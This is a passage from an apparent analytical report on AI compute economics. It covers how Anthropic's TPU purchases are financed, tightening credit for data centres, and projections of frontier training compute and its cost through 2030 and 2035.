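Outside customers may get little of this saving, because Google and its manufacturing partner Broadcom probably keep a good part of it as profit. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion to buy just over a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic. Estimates for the computing hardware in a gigawatt of Nvidia machines range from $20 billion to $32 billion, so the TPUs are no cheaper per gigawatt. They could be cheaper per FLOP if they do more computation per watt. Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind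 serviciile cloud* reports that Thomas Kurian, head of Google's cloud business, said Anthropic's order reflected the value for money it had seen from TPUs over several years, but Kurian has a commercial interest in saying so.

Amazon's Trainium is harder to judge because Anthropic's contract for at least $110 billion covers Amazon's cloud services in general, and its filing does not list Trainium separately. The contract shows that Amazon has a very large customer for its chip, but not what the customer pays per chip or how much Amazon saves by not buying GPUs.

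OpenAI is the latest of the three to design its own chips. In October 2025, it announced plans with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of them. With as many chips per gigawatt as Colossus 2, that would be about 4.6 million chips, so a design cost of $1 billion would add only about $220 to the cost of each. OpenAI has less experience than Google in getting a chip and its software ready on time, and a one-year delay would cancel a 30% saving.

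A custom chip is also harder to resell, which matters to anyone who lends money against it. Thousands of companies have software that runs on Nvidia's GPUs, and several trackers publish rental prices for those GPUs. Second-hand TPUs have fewer potential buyers, and those buyers would have to adapt their software.

### How lenders pay for the machines

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of the TPU deal. Lenders set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction. This company, rather than Anthropic, borrows up to $34.5 billion and buys the TPU racks, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the loan never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize.

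| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom covers their losses up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the racks sold for half their cost, or about $17 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders about $13 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing.

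Broadcom takes this risk because it earns money on each TPU system. Its promise may lower the interest rate on the $24 billion of A2 debt by up to 2.75 percentage points, the gap between the A2 and B rates, which would save $660 million a year. The actual saving is smaller because A2 lenders would be repaid before B lenders even without the promise.

Five project companies took out separate loans for the buildings, borrowing $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Fluidstack rents the buildings and passes the capacity on to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this backing, the debt for the Lake Mariner site in New York State has an interest rate of 7.75%, partly because the lenders also face the risk of construction delays.

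Google is therefore exposed to Anthropic as an investor, a supplier and a guarantor. Mint's *AI spending vs returns* reports that the Bank for International Settlements found a significant portion of financing and commercial relationships in AI to be circular in this way. Guarantees make each loan safer for the lender but concentrate the losses from one large failure on a few companies.

### If credit tightens

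In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic deals that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Investors started selling AI debt that October. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports how much the extra interest that investors demand, compared with safe bonds, had risen in the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Median increase, percentage points |
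|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 17.5%, while it expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, secured by Nvidia chips. An owner who borrows the full $38 billion for a site and repays it steadily owes about $19 billion on average, so borrowing at 17.5% instead of 7.5% would add about $1.9 billion a year. That would raise the owner's yearly cost from $8.5 billion to $10.4 billion per gigawatt, more than the $9.2 billion CoreWeave earns. At the unsecured rate, CoreWeave would lose money on a new site unless it charged more than it does now.

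Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, and that its chief executive said waiting buyers would take all its capacity. But interest cost the company $846 million in that quarter, four times its operating income. It has ruled out more unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027 and is relying more on customers for capital, with about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits expected within three months.

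Tighter credit also makes flexible contracts harder to get. Investors have become wary of deals that let the customer leave, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. One hedge fund turned down a data centre because the customer could leave if construction ran more than three months late. Oracle added to the worry by giving notice that it would seek to defer payments if its New Mexico site was delayed. Providers that need loans must increasingly ask their customers for firm commitments, so a developer that wants to be able to leave will need a provider with its own money, such as SpaceX.

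Existing machines would mostly keep running through a credit squeeze, because a chip can still be rented out after its owner goes bankrupt. Supply would suffer later, as providers ordered fewer machines. Some projects have already secured funding. Oracle said in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded, and the lenders behind Anthropic's TPUs have committed to pay as the racks arrive. EnterpriseAM's *Investors turn on the debt behind the AI build-out* (2026) counts at least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, but it links these to local opposition and other physical obstacles, so the count does not measure the effect of credit.

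The largest cloud companies would be least affected, because they can pay for much of their building from earnings and still borrow cheaply. Smaller clouds, which start-ups and university groups often use, would have to build less. Their customers would pay higher rents if demand held up. But if lenders had pulled back because demand was falling, rents would drop, and developers with long contracts would pay more than the market price.

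## 2024 to 2026: projections to 2030 and the limits they rest on

Power, chips and data would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, or 400 times the compute of Grok 4. The supercomputer for that run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so funding may limit developers before electricity does. Most forecasters expect fast growth until 2027 or 2028 but disagree about what happens after that.

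### What power, chips and data would allow

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run one developer could carry out under each of four limits.

| Limit | What one developer or the world might have by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
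| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays inside the machine) | Somewhat larger batches of data than today | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

If training compute keeps growing fourfold each year, it will reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and Epoch AI concluded that a training run of this size was likely to be feasible. The run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4. Epoch AI did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for it.

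Epoch AI expected power to become the limit first, although power needs grow much more slowly than compute. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 MW, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

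That is more than most single sites could get, so a developer would probably have to link several. Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 30 GW available for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW. New power stations would be affordable compared with the cost of the chips, but transmission lines typically take about ten years to build.

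The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI thought production was limited less by making the processors than by advanced packaging, in which the manufacturer TSMC joins them to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use.

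The data estimate is the least certain. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the indexed web has around 500 trillion. Training on 30 times as much text would justify 30 times as many parameters, and so 900 times the compute. Images and video might roughly double the available data.

Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens of data per parameter. Nesov (2025) points out in *Slowdown After 2028* that sparse models need far more, and suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters at a time. At that ratio, the same data supports a twelfth as much compute, which lowers Epoch AI's range to between 5 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The bottom of that range is about what the largest machine of 2026 could do in three months.

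Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, though Epoch AI's highest figure already allows for ten repetitions. They can also use existing models to write new training data. Epoch AI guesses that this would roughly double the compute needed, and left such data out of its estimates.

Latency is a more distant limit. A developer feeds data to the model in batches, and each batch must pass through every layer before the next can start. Larger models have more layers, and extra chips do not shorten the wait between layers.

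### One company's share of the chips

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, looked at a single company instead of the whole world. He wrote it as background for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027. He estimated that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year until December 2027:

1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) × 1.5 (a larger share of them) ≈ 3.4

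The first two factors would raise the world's stock of AI compute from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the share held by each of the two or three leading companies would rise from 5–10% to 15–20%.

A company's share cannot keep growing for long, because a 20% share growing by a factor of 1.5 a year would reach 100% in four years. Dean also expected growth in the number of chips to slow to a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027, once AI had used up the spare capacity in TSMC's most advanced factories. With no further gain in share, the leading company's compute would then grow by a factor of only about 1.7 a year.

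### The same inputs in late 2026

Power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, at least at the largest sites. Colossus 2 needed about 1.5 to 1.7 GW in late November 2026, including cooling and other losses. That is already within the range Epoch AI gave for a single campus in 2030, and the site's power demand would reach 5 GW by the end of 2030 if it grew by a third each year. OpenAI's contract with Oracle covers 4.5 GW, more than half of what Epoch AI expected the best-supplied company to have for one training run.

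The chips are also arriving quickly. Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.475 million H100s in November, so a machine for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need to be about 14 times as powerful. Reaching that in four years requires growth of 1.9 times a year, much slower than the recent doubling every seven months. However, the record for one site is weak evidence about the world's supply, because a few companies can grow quickly by outbidding everyone else.

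Compute has been more expensive than Dean expected. He put the cost of an H100's worth of compute at $20,000 in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 in June come to about $32,500. The industry has made up for this by spending more. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone at $720 billion to $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. At $32,500 per H100 equivalent, that total would buy about 22 million, close to the 25 million that Dean expected the whole world to produce in the year.

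Memory has become as serious a problem as Epoch AI feared. In 2024, Epoch noted that manufacturers were expanding production of high-bandwidth memory largely by taking capacity from ordinary memory. This shift probably contributed to the memory shortage of 2026.

Late delivery can also hold back growth, even when the money is available. Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter because outside providers delivered capacity late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report. On balance, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 still looks feasible given the inputs of late 2026. Power supply looks better than it did in 2024, and memory supply looks worse.

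### Longer waits between investments

Epoch AI's article on lead times argues that investors will fund a thousandfold increase in compute in steps, waiting to see what the products of each step earn before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the lead time, because the developer eventually needs new power stations and then new chip factories. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. Building a new one takes four or five, and a single developer might need one once its investment reaches around $300 billion.

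OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would be worth $1 trillion in about 2030. Allowing for longer waits, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value in about 2035.

Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large. A company can apply for permits before it has the money, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual year or two. If AI tests became better at predicting revenue, investors would not have to wait for a product.

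The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The number of chips in Colossus 2 at least quadrupled in eight months, but large sites open in stages, so most of the wait may have come before then. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for an ordinary large data centre.

The argument applies to a company's total compute, not to individual training runs. Epoch AI thought developers could still increase training compute fivefold each year for another year or two by using a larger share of their machines for training. As of late 2026, much of that time has passed.

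### How long a training run can usefully last

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that extending a run beyond about 8.6 months is not worthwhile.

The reason is that a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by 1.35, or about 4 together. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation but means using older chips and methods for the whole run. The best length in years is

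1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.72

which is 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training compute has been growing by a factor of 5 a year, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year if runs stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by paying for more chips. They can also add newly bought chips during a run. The calculation fits a single uninterrupted run better than recent practice, in which developers keep training a model after its first release and can adopt new methods as they go.

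### When everyone buys at once

A single developer who doubles its order pays roughly twice as much. If the whole industry does so, prices rise. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI, includes this effect. Its formula for the cost of new compute, compared with the cost when there are no shortages, is equivalent to

cost multiple = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is the compute the world adds in a year as a share of its existing stock, while a and χ determine how steeply the cost rises. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2. For illustration, if a is 1 and χ is 3, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times the normal price per unit, adding as much as the whole stock costs 2.3 times, and adding three times the stock costs 7 times.

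The model also assumes that the stock loses 30% of its computing power each year to failures and obsolescence, so the first purchases of each year only replace old chips. Under these assumptions, the faster the industry tries to grow, the less compute a given increase in spending adds.

The rise in memory prices in 2026 is the kind of cost increase the formula describes. From 2023 to 2025, however, better chips more than offset any shortages, even though the industry was expanding fast. Even with such cost increases, *GATE* finds that it is best to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious.

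### What happens when spending stops rising

Nesov's argument is about money. He compares the roughly 24,000 Nvidia A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. The second system would be about 160 times as fast, which means growth of 3.55 times a year.

The cost of the largest machine grew by a factor of 2.35 a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, the largest machine would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 machine was just possible, but he did not expect anyone to pay for the 2030 one unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

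Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. Training compute would have increased about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. The next 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

and so last until about 2050. This is Jones's argument about renters with fixed budgets, applied to the richest companies in the world.

One commenter replied that chips might keep getting more plentiful even if budgets stopped growing, because manufacturers would have to accept smaller profits. He expected growth of about 1.56 times a year, which would shorten the 22.6 years to about 17. Nesov answered that removing all avoidable profit on the chips would cut the cost of a machine by at most 60%. This one-time saving would be worth 2.8 years of progress, and growth would then return to its former rate.

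Another commenter expected AI progress to continue at nearly full speed for two or three years after growth in compute slowed, because developers take time to learn how to use the machines they already have.

In response to concerns about funding, Epoch AI argues that an AI able to do even a small part of workers' jobs would justify investments of trillions of dollars, because the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year. This is a good reason to think spending could continue beyond 2028, but only if revenue arrives in time to persuade investors.

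### What companies spend and earn

Spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Their combined planned spending for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. The total mixes periods, because Microsoft's $170 billion seems to cover its financial year to June 2027.

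The figures for 2027 are less firm. 聯合新聞網 reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, will spend more than $300 billion, but the finance chief it quotes promised only a significant increase. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus sites, up from $88 billion of total investment in 2026, but it repeats the Financial Times and gives no source for the plan.

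Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is 1.6 times the spending planned for 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies. If price-performance also improves by a factor of 1.49, these companies would buy about 2.4 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026. The true figure would be lower because part of the extra money pays for more expensive memory.

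The companies can no longer cover this from their earnings. Google, Meta and Amazon had $36 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but fell short by $45 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Only Microsoft still had money left. Five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Bank of America expects the cloud companies' shortfall to reach about $163 billion in 2027. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders, who had become more cautious by December.

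AI developers' revenue has grown even faster than spending. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its compute costs grew nearly fourfold, to $8.95 billion, and so fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

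Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by thezvi. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third, Anthropic will still bring in about $50 billion in 2026, more than the $45 billion Dean had forecast for the leading company.

Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay for the compute it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the providers have delivered everything. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need $187 billion in annual revenue, or 2.8 times its third-quarter rate.

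Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's yearly spending on compute at about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. If spending kept growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, it would pass $60 billion in 2027 and reach about $670 billion in 2030. The 2027 figure is realistic, because OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year. The 2030 figure is only an extrapolation, and a company would need revenue close to Amazon's to support it.

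### How much of the money goes into training

Much of this compute will never train a new model. Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 shows the main division:

| Use of compute | Cost, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

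The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic does not say how it split the $5.93 billion between final training runs and experiments, but Epoch AI's findings on other developers suggest that final runs were the smaller part.

Dean forecast how a leading AI company would divide its compute. In 2026, 40% would go to training runs, 20% to generating training data, 6% to experiments, 4% to running AI researchers, 28% to serving customers and 2% to monitoring. By late 2027, training runs would fall to 20% and experiments would rise to 35%. With the share for training runs halved, the company's total compute could double without its training runs getting any larger. Dean describes this part of his forecast as a best guess, and the change depends on AI systems doing much of the research.

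The largest training run does not have to grow with the largest supercomputer. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, for which Nesov suggests about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No public estimate of training compute exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether it has risen again. Safety concerns also interrupted training in 2026, when OpenAI paused runs of its latest models and Anthropic delayed a powerful new one.

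With its November 2026 capacity, Colossus 2 could have performed about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if SpaceXAI had used all of it for one run at 40% of peak speed. That is nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. SpaceXAI instead rents part of the site to other companies, which earns money immediately, while a larger model might not.

### Three projections from the same starting run

Starting from one machine and varying only how fast the price of its successors grows shows the effect of spending. A machine with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, which Colossus 2 had in June 2026, costs $36 billion and needs 0.95 GW for its computing hardware. In three and a half months at 40% of peak speed, it performs 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which matches the figure Nesov calculated for Abilene and is more than any reported training run.

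Owning a site costs about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, so the run costs $2.3 billion, or 6.5% of the price of the machine. That would be about a fifth of what Anthropic spends in a year on compute for training, research and internal use. All three projections keep the length of the run and the share of the machine it uses constant, and assume price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year.

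In the first projection, spending stays at its 2026 level. In the second, it grows with revenue, by a factor of 1.5 a year. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so this rate is realistic for now, though few companies have sustained it for nine years. In the third, the cost of the machine grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, the recent trend Nesov found.

| Projection | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Cost of the run | Cost of the machine |
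|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | $2.3 billion | $36 billion |
| Flat spending | 2030 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | $2.3 billion | $36 billion |
| Flat spending | 2035 | 8 × 10²⁸ | $2.3 billion | $36 billion |
| Growth with revenue | 2030 | 8 × 10²⁸ | $12 billion | $180 billion |
| Growth with revenue | 2035 | 3 × 10³⁰ | $90 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Recent trend | 2030 | 5 × 10²⁹ | $71 billion | $1.1 trillion |
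| Recent trend | 2035 | 2 × 10³² | $5.1 trillion | $79 trillion |

The recent trend cannot last until 2035. The machine would cost $79 trillion by then, more than the world's workers are paid in a year, and the training run would exceed even the highest estimate of the latency limit. It is also doubtful that the trend can last until 2030. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 2030 machine would need about 29 GW, nearly all the power that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI in the United States. To keep pace with the cost, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow from $67 billion a year, its third-quarter rate, to $2 trillion in 2030.

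On this trend, the cost of the training run would pass $233 billion, the limit Epoch AI used in 2023, in about 2032. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation also gave 2032. The cost of the machine would pass $233 billion by early 2029, so a developer that had to buy it outright would reach the limit three years sooner.

If spending grows with revenue, the 2030 supercomputer would need about 5 GW, close to the maximum Epoch AI thought a single campus could get. It would cost close to the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030. The training run would use 20 times as much compute as in 2026, but less than half of what Epoch AI considered feasible. Money would then limit growth more than power or chips would.

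This projection depends heavily on the assumed growth in revenue. If revenue grew 25% a year, the machine would cost $88 billion in 2030 and $270 billion in 2035. If it doubled every year, the machine would cost $580 billion in 2030 and $18 trillion in 2035, which again seems impossible.

Total industry spending on compute looks unlikely to stay flat before 2030, since developers have already signed contracts for far more compute. It is quite possible, though, that spending on training runs will stay flat. A company could spend all the additional money on serving customers and running experiments, and its largest run would still grow nearly fourfold by 2030 if chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. If they improve by a factor of 1.49 instead, the flat-spending run of 2035 would be about 75% larger.

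The size of the starting run is just as uncertain. If the largest run of 2026 was no bigger than Grok 4's, every compute figure in the table is eight times too high. Developers would make up that difference in less than two years on the recent trend, or in six years if spending stayed flat.
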